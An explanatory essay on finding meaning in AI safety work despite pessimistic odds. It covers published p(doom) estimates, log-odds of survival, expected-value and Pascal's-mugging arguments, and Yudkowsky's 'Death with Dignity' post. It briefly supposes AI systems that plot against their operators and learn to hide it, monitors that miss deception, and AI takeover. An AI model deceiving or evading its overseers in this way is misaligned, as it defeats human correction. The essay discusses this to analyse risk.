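# Finding meaning in AI safety work when success seems unlikely

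## What it means to expect failure in AI safety work

AI safety is research and policy work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Alignment researchers try to make systems that do what their developers and users intend, while others test models for dangerous abilities or design controls meant to hold even if a model works against its operators. Political work includes laws, treaties, company policies and public campaigns. Much of this effort responds to the worry that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at nearly everything, that it will pursue ends nobody intended, and that people will be unable to stop it. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research and advocacy organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, says its research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human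 AI this decade.

Here, "AI catastrophe" means human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. This is narrower than the range of outcomes in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), which covers loss of control to AI, catastrophic misuse by people (for example, with biological weapons), and the concentration of power among a few people. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen counts only if it kills everyone or permanently ends human control. A tyranny that a few people run with the help of AI does not count, because humans would still be in control.

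P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The estimate is close to useless until they say which outcome they mean and by what date.

Some people who work on AI safety expect the work to fail but continue anyway. Whether that is sensible, and how they cope with it, depends on what exactly they expect to fail.

### Three ways to expect failure

A researcher who calls success unlikely may mean that humanity probably won't survive, that her own project probably won't work, or that her contribution probably won't change anything, even if other people succeed. These beliefs are easy to confuse, but she can hold one without holding the others.

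A safety researcher can expect her own project to fail and make no difference to whether humanity survives, yet still think survival is likely. Suppose forty research projects are under way, each with an independent 5% chance of working, and humanity survives if at least one works. All forty fail with probability 0.95^40, or about 13%, so humanity survives with probability of about 87%. A researcher who runs one of the projects should be 95% confident that hers will fail. She should be even more confident that it won't change the outcome, because it does so only if it works and the other thirty-nine all fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95^39, or about 0.7%.

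In a worse world with only ten projects, each with a 1% chance of success, humanity survives with probability just under 10%. The chance that any one project makes the difference, by succeeding when the other nine fail, is 0.01 × 0.99^9, or about 0.9%. That is slightly higher than in the hopeful world, where another project would probably have saved everyone anyway. Pessimism about humanity's survival therefore does not by itself imply that one's own work matters less.

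The assumption of independence is unrealistic. If all forty projects rest on the same wrong guess about how superintelligence will behave, they will all fail, and the 87% figure is much too high. This changes the numbers, but the distinction still holds.

It is normal for researchers to expect their own projects to fail, and people who develop drugs work with that expectation for their whole careers. Expecting humanity to die out is different, and it is much less common in AI safety than the field's most outspoken members might suggest.

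### Who expects what

The best-known recent estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In early September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints the post, in which he also concedes that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His figure is a lower bound and covers only extinction within ten years. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits the time frame.

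In the same days, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. Zeteo reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said at the time that he did not know his probabilities for literal extinction, but thought humanity would be lucky to find and keep to a safe path at the current pace.

A forecast with a much shorter window appeared in November. Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris as seeing "a very real possibility (maybe 20%) that within a year" AI misalignment stops people from living normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. Wilkins's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (2026) attributes nearly the same sentence to Paul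 Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on OpenAI's board. Shlegeris is more likely to be the author, because Wennerberg wrote five days earlier and describes a written post that a newspaper reporter answered. The 20% covers far more than extinction. It would include a major war that AI set off, even if most people survived.

Christiano's own estimates need the same care. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, there is superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. This is a forecast of what AI could do, and a system might have that power without using it. In a lecture that Wilkins reports, Christiano spoke of "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover", but he was assuming that developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, which he is urging them not to do.

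The most pessimistic estimates come from MIRI. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked there, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (Bensinger, 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). One question was how likely it is that the value of the future will be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended. The five respondents from MIRI answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

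Those answers are grim, but they are not estimates of the chance of extinction. One respondent to the survey pointed out that the wording could cover a future far better than the present, if that future could have been drastically better still. Another, who had answered 50%, thought that something like 15% fitted a narrower reading. The question also had no time limit. The gap between Hubinger's 10% and a MIRI researcher's 70% therefore does not show how much they disagree.

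The median answer to that question among everyone who replied to Bensinger was 30%, and the median for the companion question, on the harm from doing too little technical safety research, was 20%. In 2017 Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability of more than 10% to a claim close to the companion question, but only 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations who answered (58%) did so.

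AI researchers as a whole were even less worried. The research group AI Impacts has polled them repeatedly since 2016, and in its third poll half gave a probability of 5% or more to extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who already feared the worst.

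Most of the field does not expect to fail, or at least did not when these surveys were taken. The surveys' likely biases strengthen this conclusion because they probably raised the estimates. Bensinger's respondents knew that he took the risk very seriously, and people like Dietterich chose not to take part. However, Bensinger's survey predates ChatGPT, and the estimates from autumn 2026 are a poor sample because they come from people who chose to speak in public. Even so, all the recent figures are below 50%, except Christiano's conditional estimate of 50%.

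Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public hears "10%" from a senior scientist as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. He is right that these percentages are personal judgements, but how much that matters depends on how they are used. Someone who believes that humanity has a 10% chance has to live with that belief whether or not it is well founded, but anyone who cites the figure to justify a career or a treaty should explain better where it came from.

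### What moved the estimates in autumn 2026

METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario, responded promptly in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Until then, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had put the chance of reaching that point before 2029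 at 50%.

Shorter timelines don't necessarily mean a higher p(doom), but they raise it if safety work needs years that it will no longer get, which worries the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. But he thinks some forecasters are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and calls it realistic but unlikely that humanity loses control of its future that year.

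Tadepalli (2026) objects more strongly in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research at one company. To build AI that beats top experts at virtually every intellectual task, developers may also need data from fields outside AI research, and faster programming does not help them collect it faster. METR's finding therefore gives people who already doubted that step no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also suspects that growing computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. His first argument seems stronger, since it holds even if METR's figures are accurate.

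Politics could also lower the estimates. Mowshowitz allows that companies or governments might agree to pace or pause the most advanced development, and Christiano tells Patel that the leading developers should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Anyone whose estimate assumes no slowdown is therefore partly predicting whether others will listen to them.

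Mowshowitz adds that the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, could come before AI is visibly in charge, and that both could come before anyone dies. A safety researcher might therefore come to believe that the work has already failed while daily life around her continues as normal. She could also be wrong, because there may be no clear sign of when that point has passed.

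### Four questions that low odds raise

Whether the work is justified is a question about reasons for action, and the answer can be yes even if the odds of survival are poor. The mathematician Timothy Gowers recently joined the advisory panel of an institute that aims to bring mathematicians into AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) argues for doing so by calculating that if mathematicians lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. An expected value is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability and then summed. By the same calculation, the researcher with one of forty projects saves some 55 million lives in expectation, though she will almost certainly change nothing. Critics will attack the 0.1 figure, which nobody knows how to measure.

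*Does the work have meaning?* Even if the arithmetic is sound and she accepts it, she still has to face the 99.3% of cases in which her work doesn't change the outcome. In some of those cases, nobody survives to benefit from anything. A calculation made before the outcome is known does not settle whether her years of effort would be worthwhile even then, because that depends on what makes an activity worthwhile.

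What keeps a person doing this work is a psychological question, and the answer may be unflattering. Wennerberg suspects that some people who warn of an AI apocalypse enjoy it a little, because they can picture themselves fighting a machine army and winning glory even if they lose. If he is right, this explains some of their persistence but doesn't justify it. Drake Thomas of Anthropic gave a plainer motive in one of the posts that Zeteo collected, saying he was simply scared and would immediately give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Justification doesn't guarantee motivation either, since a person may find the case for the work unanswerable and still be unable to start.

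Outsiders often judge researchers' sincerity by what seems to motivate them. Wilkins asks why researchers who believe their company's products could wipe out humanity do not spend every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls. This is a fair challenge to their choice of job, but it is weaker evidence about their beliefs, because a frightened person may still conclude that sabotage would not help.

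Gowers admits that part of him had resisted thinking hard about extinction because he feared the moral responsibilities that would follow. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of death within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that chance. For someone in that position, the effort may be a comfort even if it fails. People can also take comfort in a false belief that things will be fine, or in making peace with extinction, though those who have made peace with it may not work very hard to prevent it. The people with the bleakest forecasts do not sound as if they have made peace with it. In September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, marked the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*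 by giving away a thousand copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

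## How to judge effort when the odds of survival are low

The researcher with one of the ten weak projects has about a 0.9% chance of making the difference to humanity's survival. Whether that justifies the effort depends partly on how she measures her contribution. She can measure how much her work raises the probability of survival, or how much it multiplies the odds. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions when the probability is near zero.

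### Odds, log-odds and the S-shaped curve

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p/(1−p). A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, they are measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds. A graph of probability against log-odds is an S-shaped logistic curve, steepest in the middle and flattening at both ends. When the probability is that of survival, the graph is called the logistic success curve.

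*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that converting probabilities to log-odds "stretches out" those near zero and one. Chances of 1% and 0.01% are less than a percentage point apart, but their log-odds differ by 6.7 bits. The log-odds of 50% and 60% differ by only 0.6 bits.

The table shows how much one added bit raises the chance of survival from four starting points. The last column multiplies that gain by the roughly 8.2 billion people now alive.

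| Starting probability | Odds | Log-odds (bits) | After one more bit | Gain (percentage points) | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.4 billion |
| 10% | 1:9 | −3.2 | 18.2% | 8.2 | 670 million |
| 1% | 1:99 | −6.6 | 1.98% | 0.98 | 80 million |
| 0.01% | 1:9,999 | −13.3 | 0.02% | 0.01 | 820,000 |

For a small push, the slope of the curve gives the gain in probability per unit of log-odds. With natural logarithms the slope is p(1−p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 1%. (With log-odds in bits, it is 0.69 times as large.) The same small push therefore raises the probability about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%. The gain at 99% is as small as at 1%, so someone who is nearly sure things will go well has no more to gain by working than someone who is nearly sure they won't. The psychologist John Atkinson's formula for motivation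 has the same p(1−p) shape.

Effort may not move the world steadily along this curve. It does in a simple model where humanity survives if safety research reaches a certain quality, and luck makes the final quality uncertain, following a bell-shaped logistic distribution. Equal improvements in research then shift the bell by equal amounts and add the same number of bits, however high the required quality is. Real research may not fit this model. If the first few problems are easy and the rest nearly impossible, each additional bit will take more effort than the last.

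Yudkowsky drew a practical lesson from the curve in MIRI's 2017 *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about a company building trading drones and neglecting their security. Amber, who has invested in the company, argues that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral, a security expert, replies that hard work doesn't add percentage points like that. It might improve the odds fivefold, from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against, and the chance would still round to 0.0%. Coral thinks it makes sense to look for improvements if a project starts at 15%. The same fivefold gain in the odds would raise that project's chance to 47%.

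Coral treats the curve as a reason to abandon hopeless projects. An investor can do that because there are other companies to invest in. Someone who thinks humanity as a whole is at the bottom of the curve has no alternative to switch to. Yudkowsky's 2022 proposal to help humanity "die with dignity" offers them log-odds as a measure of what they have achieved.

### Why log-odds can't be the final goal

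When the starting probability and the effect of each action are known, the action that most raises the log-odds of survival also most raises the probability. When the effects are uncertain, maximising average log-odds can conflict with maximising the probability of survival. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance, and a risky plan is equally likely to leave it with 3% or 0.1%. The average is 1.55%, so the plan raises the probability of survival by more than half, and anyone who just wants people to survive should take it. But the average log-odds fall from −6.6 bits to −7.5, because log-odds drop steeply as the probability nears zero, so someone maximising average log-odds would reject the plan.

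She would also refuse free information if she judged her options by average log-odds. Suppose a test will move her estimate of survival from 1% to either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal probability. The average estimate stays at 1%, but the average log-odds fall by 1.2 bits. The test makes no one less safe, and its result may help her choose what to do next. Expected value does not have this defect, because it counts the change in probability.

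### Why people count in bits all the same

Measuring progress in bits lets people who disagree about the odds agree about how much progress they have made. Suppose two people are trying to guess the code of a safe, and one thinks it has three digits while the other thinks it has six. If they find out the first digit, both should agree that they have gained about 3.3 bits, since the odds are now roughly ten times better. In percentage points they would disagree about the gain, because the optimist's chance has risen from 0.1% to 1% and the pessimist's from 0.0001% to 0.001%.

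Gains from separate factors also add up, which is the best reason to care about bits at the bottom of the curve. Ten bits raise a one-in-a-million chance of survival to only about 0.1%, but another ten raise it to 51%. Removing any one of the twenty, even the first, would lower the final figure to 34%. A person who adds an early bit has therefore done as much as a person who adds a late one, provided that the other nineteen are also added. If they aren't, her bit was worth almost nothing, and she may have no way of knowing which case she is in.

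The improvements must also be independent for their benefits to add up. For example, a second monitoring system provides little extra protection if it misses the same kinds of deception as the first.

A smaller advantage of measuring in bits is that progress stays visible. If the chance of survival starts at 0.01%, a project that doubles the odds and one that improves them by 5% both seem to achieve nothing, because the chance is still about 0%. In bits, the first project gains 1 and the second gains 0.07. A researcher can use this to choose between them, but not to decide whether either is worth her time.

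### If the gloomy estimate is wrong

A forecast of near-certain failure may be mistaken. Suppose a researcher gives 80% weight to a gloomy world where humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival and 20% to a hopeful world where it has a 30% chance, and that her work would add one bit in either world, doubling the odds of survival. In the gloomy world, the chance of survival rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, which contributes 0.08 percentage points after the 80% weighting. In the hopeful world, it rises from 30% to 46.2%, which contributes 3.23 points after the 20% weighting. Her work adds about 3.3 points in all, and about 98% of that comes from the hopeful world, even though she thinks it is probably not the real one.

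Even if she cuts the hopeful world's weight to 1%, it still accounts for more than 60% of the gain, although the total gain falls to about 0.26 points.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the work adds a bit in both worlds. A technique that helps only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy might add its bit only in the hopeful world, which would be worth 3.23 points. A desperate measure that helps only in the gloomy world would add 0.08 points. The technique has about forty times the expected value, yet someone who counted average bits would score it at 0.2 and the desperate measure at 0.8, and choose the desperate measure.

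Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, advises against acting as if the hopeful world were real. Even if alignment ends up easy, he argues, a person who bets on one particular way for it to be easy will probably have picked the wrong one. He recommends that people who think things look doomed try to maximise the log-odds of success, as a more robust way to benefit from lucky breaks. His argument fits the numbers above if the hopeful 20% is made up of ten different worlds with 2% each. Even if a plan that fits only one of them raised survival there from 30% to 100%, it would add only 1.4 percentage points overall, less than half of what the all-purpose bit adds.

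The overall percentage can also mislead. Her two worlds average out at a 6.1% chance of survival, but if the chance were 6.1% in both, one bit would add 5.4 points, not 3.3. In a more extreme case, one bit adds 16.7 points if humanity's chance is exactly 50%, but less than 0.1 if "50%" means that she can't tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 99.9%. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* makes a similar point about a campaign to lobby a council, which is more likely to work if the vote is open than if the result is nearly settled and the campaigners don't know which way. A middling p(doom) therefore doesn't by itself show that effort will achieve much.

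### The expected-value case

The simple argument for working at low odds is that a small chance of a vast good is worth a great deal. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* ("EU" is expected utility) credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with the idea that even if humanity is probably doomed, trying hard is still worth about as much as saving a planetary civilisation. A good future could be so large that even a small fraction of it would exceed everything now on Earth. The post compares worrying about a fixed amount of doom to worrying about sunk costs, money already spent that can't be recovered. If nobody can do anything about 95 percentage points of the risk, the decision depends on the other five.

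The eight million expected lives that Gowers calculated include only people alive today. But his figure covers what mathematicians might achieve as a group, and how hard that is depends on humanity's current chance of survival. Raising it from 50% to 50.1% takes a gain of about 0.006 bits in log-odds, while raising it from 0.1% to 0.2% takes a whole bit, about 170 times as much. Using the eight million figure when the chance is 0.1% therefore means assuming that mathematicians can double it.

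One person's contribution is smaller still. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures it in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, or about 8,200 expected lives if the catastrophe is extinction. One of its models assumes that 350 people work in the field, that 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce. Under those assumptions, one more career averts 49 microdooms. The post calls its models "extremely naive and simple" and says the result is very sensitive to the size of the field. With 1,500 people, the same formula gives about 12 microdooms, or roughly a one-in-86,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe.

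*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, from April 2026, shows how imprecise such estimates are. Its low case is 830 years of life saved per researcher and its median case is 5 million. The median assumes about six times as many years of life at stake and a quarter as many researchers to share the credit. Nobody knows how far the research lowers the risk, and different guesses about that account for the remaining factor of 250 in the 6,000-fold gap.

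A small chance of personally making a difference is not in itself a good objection to the work, because expected value already accounts for it. The risk of doing harm is more worrying. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* argues that the hard part is making one's impact positive, since worthless research wastes attention and exaggerated results encourage false hope. If a project is 60% likely to help and 40% likely to do equal harm, its expected value is a fifth of that of a project certain to help. As the chance of helping falls towards 50%, the expected value approaches zero, however large the stakes. Spending an extra year checking that a project helps may therefore be more valuable than spending it on the project itself.

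### Tiny probabilities of huge stakes

Critics sometimes compare this kind of argument to Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and says, without evidence, that something incredibly bad will happen otherwise. He is surely lying, but if the threatened harm is big enough, paying has the higher expected value. Since he can always invent a bigger harm, a person who strictly maximizes expected value can be robbed by anybody.

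Defenders of AI safety usually answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by saying that they think a catastrophe is quite likely, so they aren't relying on tiny probabilities. Speyer, in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, accepts this reply but points out that it fails for people who have nearly given up hope. If the odds of survival are so low that one needs logarithms to track them, appealing to how good the future could be repeats the mugger's argument, with a promised utopia in place of a threat.

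A low probability isn't enough to make an argument Pascalian, however. Speyer puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at around one in a hundred million, and wearing a seatbelt is still sensible. In the microdoom model, even if 100,000 people could reduce the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points instead of 20, one more career in a field of 1,500 would have about a one-in-17-million chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is higher than the chance of the crash. That is about 475 lives saved in expectation, which would be a good record for a doctor. But a career takes decades, while putting on a seatbelt takes two seconds, and the microdoom figures are guesses rather than statistics like those insurers have for crashes.

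Counting only people alive today also caps the stakes, so imagining a larger future can't rescue a hopeless plan. If the whole field can raise the odds of survival by no more than about two in a million, one more career saves less than one life in expectation, and the researcher should probably do something else. Counting trillions of future people could justify the work even if the field could add much less, but it also exposes the researcher to Pascal's mugging, so the expected-value case is most convincing when it doesn't depend on future people.

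Speyer also questions whether the odds are really so low. Even if a person's best model implies that humanity will almost certainly not survive, her overall estimate should allow for what the model leaves out. In the two-world example, that allowance raised the odds from 0.1% to 6%. This answers the charge of Pascalian reasoning for most pessimists, since few of them can honestly put the chance that they are wrong below 1%. It does not help someone who has already made that allowance and still arrives at odds of one in a billion.

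### How hard to work

If effort helps most on the steep part of the curve, people should work hardest when they think humanity is there. Ruby, a writer on the forum LessWrong, agrees in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*. Ruby would work more and play less in the middle of "the S-curve of hope", and sacrifice less of the present at the bottom. Ruby credits Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, with the idea of a trade between one's selves in different worlds. The self whose work can make a difference gives up her evenings, and in exchange the self who can achieve little enjoys hers.

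Scott Garrabrant worked out a version of this trade in *Respecting your local preferences*. Two-thirds of a person wants to save the world and one-third wants to play video games. She might be in any of five worlds, and an hour's work achieves twice as much in world 2 as in world 1, three times as much in world 3, and so on. Her two sides strike a Nash bargain, which maximises the product, rather than the sum, of what each side gets, weighted by its share of her.

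If the playful side doesn't mind which world it gets to play in, she should play full-time in worlds 1 and 2 and work full-time in the others. Garrabrant thinks this exploits the playful side, since a game in some other world doesn't satisfy an urge to play tonight. When he gives the playful side a separate vote in each world, she spends 1 − 1/i of her time working in world i, which is 0%, 50%, 67%, 75% and 80% for worlds 1 to 5.

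Under the bargain, she works only 54% of the time but achieves the same amount on average as she would by working two-thirds of the time in every world.

Those moderate percentages depend on the example, in which the best world has only five times the impact of the worst. Eric Neyman generalised the model in *Solving for the optimal work-life balance* and found that the answers become nearly all-or-nothing when impact varies widely. For the same two-thirds altruist, any world with less than a third of the average impact calls for no work, and a world with fifty times the average calls for at least 99%. The logistic curve produces differences of this size, since a small push achieves about 210 times as much at 30% as at 0.1%.

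Nobody knows which world she is in, though, and Neyman thinks this restores some balance. He suggests, though he isn't sure he believes it, that a person who is 70% confident of being in a high-impact world might work about 70% of the time. This looks doubtful in the two-world example. The researcher would work a fifth of the time because she gives the hopeful world a fifth of the weight, regardless of how much more her work achieves there. If she can't tell the worlds apart, she also can't rest in one and work in the other, and an ordinary Nash bargain between her two sides would keep her at two-thirds. All the models imply that a person should ease off as her work loses its effect, but they don't establish by how much.

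The trade also works only if the other self keeps her side. A commenter asked Neyman how a person playing games in a low-impact world could be confident that her counterpart was really working, and he agreed that she can bargain only with selves she expects to keep the deal. A researcher who works less because things look hopeless should therefore ask whether she worked harder when things looked better.

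## What the 2022 "Death with Dignity" post asked people to do

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post whose title announced MIRI's new "Death With Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people should try to help it die with slightly more dignity. Nearly all of the post was serious, though its publication on April Fools' Day made some readers wonder whether he meant it. He had been using the phrase for months.

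### Where the phrase came from

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky took questions in an online chat from invited, mostly anonymous participants. One asked what he would have the field's researchers work on if he could decide. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know. He saw no way out through hard work alone, so what remained was to hope for a miracle, meaning that his picture of the problem would turn out to be wrong in some helpful way. He said that preparing for an unknown miracle probably looked like "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", where the mainline is the course of events he considers most likely.

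The transcript MIRI (2021) published that November includes a concrete case of such preparation. Yudkowsky had a few ideas he wanted to test, but they needed large machine-learning projects that were closed to outsiders and staffed by people he could trust, and he knew of no place that could run them. He wanted to build one right away because he thought any world that got lucky would probably need such a place to make use of its luck. He was also wary of stirring up public fear of AI research, because although it might bring a delay of three months or two years, it might also make it impossible to run the project that a miracle required.

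In other conversations that MIRI published that winter, dignity was a way to rank failures. Suppose an AI system openly plots against its operators and then stops. Operators who decide that their latest training has cured it have less dignity than those who realise that it may have learned to hide. It is undignified to train a system on the test meant to catch bad behaviour, and more undignified to watch it fail the test and go ahead anyway. Everybody dies in all these versions. In the last of the conversations, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), which came out a month before the post, Yudkowsky chose to describe a slower ending in which people die with "an unrealistic amount of dignity" rather than a realistic one.

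The April post turned the scale into a goal and gave it a unit.

### From survival to dignity

Yudkowsky starts from the claim that survival looks unattainable. MIRI had not solved alignment, he wrote, and nobody else was about to. One of his examples was Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks. Yudkowsky thought Olah's work would, at best, let somebody at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would ask what to do, and when nobody knew, they would carry on because the warning was uncertain and their competitors were close behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, he expected Facebook's AI lab to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

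Someone who believes humanity has almost no chance of surviving AI is at the flat bottom of the logistic success curve, where doubling the chance of survival takes it "from 0% to 0%". Few people can stay motivated by that. Yudkowsky therefore suggested that they attach their feelings to a goal they can reach, such as helping humanity die with a little more dignity than it would have without them.

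Yudkowsky measured dignity in humanity's log-odds of survival, so a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival adds one bit of dignity. The dignified action is still meant to be the one that most helps people survive, and only the measure of success changes. Researchers can achieve some dignity this year, whereas they will almost certainly fail if they aim at survival. Yudkowsky added, not very seriously, that anyone who earns humanity one dignity point dies with a hundred of their own.

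He gave two kinds of reason for valuing work that fails. The first is an ordinary argument from probability. MIRI's attempt was worth making because nobody knew beforehand that alignment would be too hard, and a serious effort might have been enough. The second is about how the end looks. Olah's work would be "a better look on our tombstone" because humanity would at least have died after somebody warned the people in charge. This reason fits the post's definition of dignity only because a species that produces such warnings is also a little more likely to survive.

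*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* compares the proposal with two alternatives. A person who can't make herself work towards a hopeless goal could change her psychology, her beliefs or, as the proposal suggests, her goal. Changing her psychology would be best, but people rarely manage it. If she talked herself into believing that success is likely, the error would spread to her other predictions and decisions. Changing her goal doesn't distort her beliefs about the world. The new goal can still mislead her when it recommends something the old one would not, as maximizing average log-odds sometimes does, but this seems less dangerous.

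The post's "real subtext", as Yudkowsky called it, was more hopeful. If he was wrong about something fundamental in a way that made the problem easier, people who had set out only to die with dignity might survive. Their ability to use that luck would depend on what they had already done. For example, a company that already had trusted safety staff and a habit of listening to them could use a new alignment technique at once, while a company without them might ignore it.

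He immediately told readers not to count on this. An engineer who is wrong about rocketry is more likely to get an earlier explosion than a rocket that needs half the fuel. So a researcher should prepare for good luck without setting her heart on it. These attitudes are compatible, since people buy fire insurance without looking forward to a fire, but they are harder to combine when one desperately wants the outcome.

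### Keep working, without pretending

In most of the post, Yudkowsky answered questions from imaginary readers. The first was whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. He called this ridiculous, because giving up would not raise the log-odds of humanity's survival. In his view, fighting a little longer adds a little dignity, and nobody needs to pretend not to mind how it ends.

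People also don't have to work as hard as they can until then. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when he thought humanity's chance was around 50%, and had somewhat burned himself out. He was now trying a little less hard and taking some time partly off. This is the trade Habryka described between selves in different worlds, with Yudkowsky having done the hard work first.

The next reader has a clever scheme for saving the world. There are strong arguments that it can't work, but he asks whether he should act as if it will, since everyone is dead anyway if those arguments are right. Yudkowsky called this kind of assumption a "comfortable improbability", meaning an unlikely assumption that someone adopts because their plan would be hopeless without it. His practical objection is that people who make one such assumption go on to make more.

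Suppose a researcher has a safety method that needs ten more years of work, so she assumes that governments will slow AI development for that long. Then she notices that the method may fail on systems smarter than people, and assumes that it won't. Later she assumes that the leading companies will adopt it, and finally that nobody else will build a dangerous system without it. Each assumption feels reasonable because she would be doomed otherwise. But if each has a 20% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only 0.16%, and her plan doesn't help in the other 99.84% of cases.

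The assumptions may well be connected. A government that could slow AI for ten years might also be able to make companies use the method. But even if each of the last three assumptions had a 50% chance given the ones before it, only 2.5% of the probability would be left. Yudkowsky complains that people who reason this way don't even count their assumptions.

The imaginary reader replies with an argument from expected utility. If humanity survives only in worlds where the scheme works, then nothing anyone does in the other worlds matters, so they can be ignored. The logic is valid given its premise. If survival really were impossible outside the 0.16% of worlds where the scheme works, the best plan for those worlds would be the best plan overall.

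However, the chance of survival has to be almost exactly zero in every other world. If the researcher's plan would raise the chance from zero to 50% in the world she has chosen, it would add 0.08 percentage points overall. A duller project that adds a tenth of a percentage point in every world is worth more. If her plan also lowers the chance by a tenth of a point in the worlds where her assumptions are false, it does more harm than good.

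Yudkowsky's main answer is that some helpful surprise is much more likely than the particular one somebody's scheme requires. In the worlds where humanity survives, the people able to use that surprise will be those who kept working on the problem as they found it. Christiano is far less gloomy, but his advice not to bet on one particular way for alignment to be easy rests on much the same point.

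Yudkowsky added that even if it did make sense to risk everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do so only once, ever. A commenter on Ladish's (2022) rival framing, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, recalled this limit as "approximately once" and found it plausible, but was slightly confused about why. The confusion is understandable, because the rule makes sense for long shots but counts assumptions instead of measuring how much probability is left. Two assumptions at 90% each leave 81%, which is four times as much as a single one at 20%.

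Desperate schemes have other problems. In an untested field with many ways to fail, Yudkowsky thought, a plan does much worse than it seems to on paper. If a plan looked certain to work even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance in practice. If it looked 40% likely to work, he would give it none. He didn't derive these numbers, and the second would rule out a great deal of research if everyone took it literally. (The researcher whose project has a 5% chance could answer that her figure already includes the discount.)

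He also thought such schemes were usually harmful, because the people who invent them tend to dismiss objections by saying everyone is doomed anyway, and they take resources from more realistic work that might be able to use a lucky break. Another commenter responding to Ladish pointed out that having different groups commit to different schemes is especially bad, because each scheme can reduce the remaining chance of success if its own assumption is false.

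### Panic, lies and ethics

Yudkowsky advised people who felt like running through the streets wailing to have the breakdown in private or with a trusted friend. If people who believe in the danger can't control themselves, he argued, others will associate the belief with foolish behaviour, and everyone who holds it will be in a worse position if a real chance appears.

Yudkowsky still wanted people to speak openly. He had tried for a while to avoid saying things that might cause panic, but it hadn't particularly worked, and he now saw no plans left for panic to disrupt. He thought that if people survive, it will be partly because they talked about the danger, even at the risk of alarming somebody.

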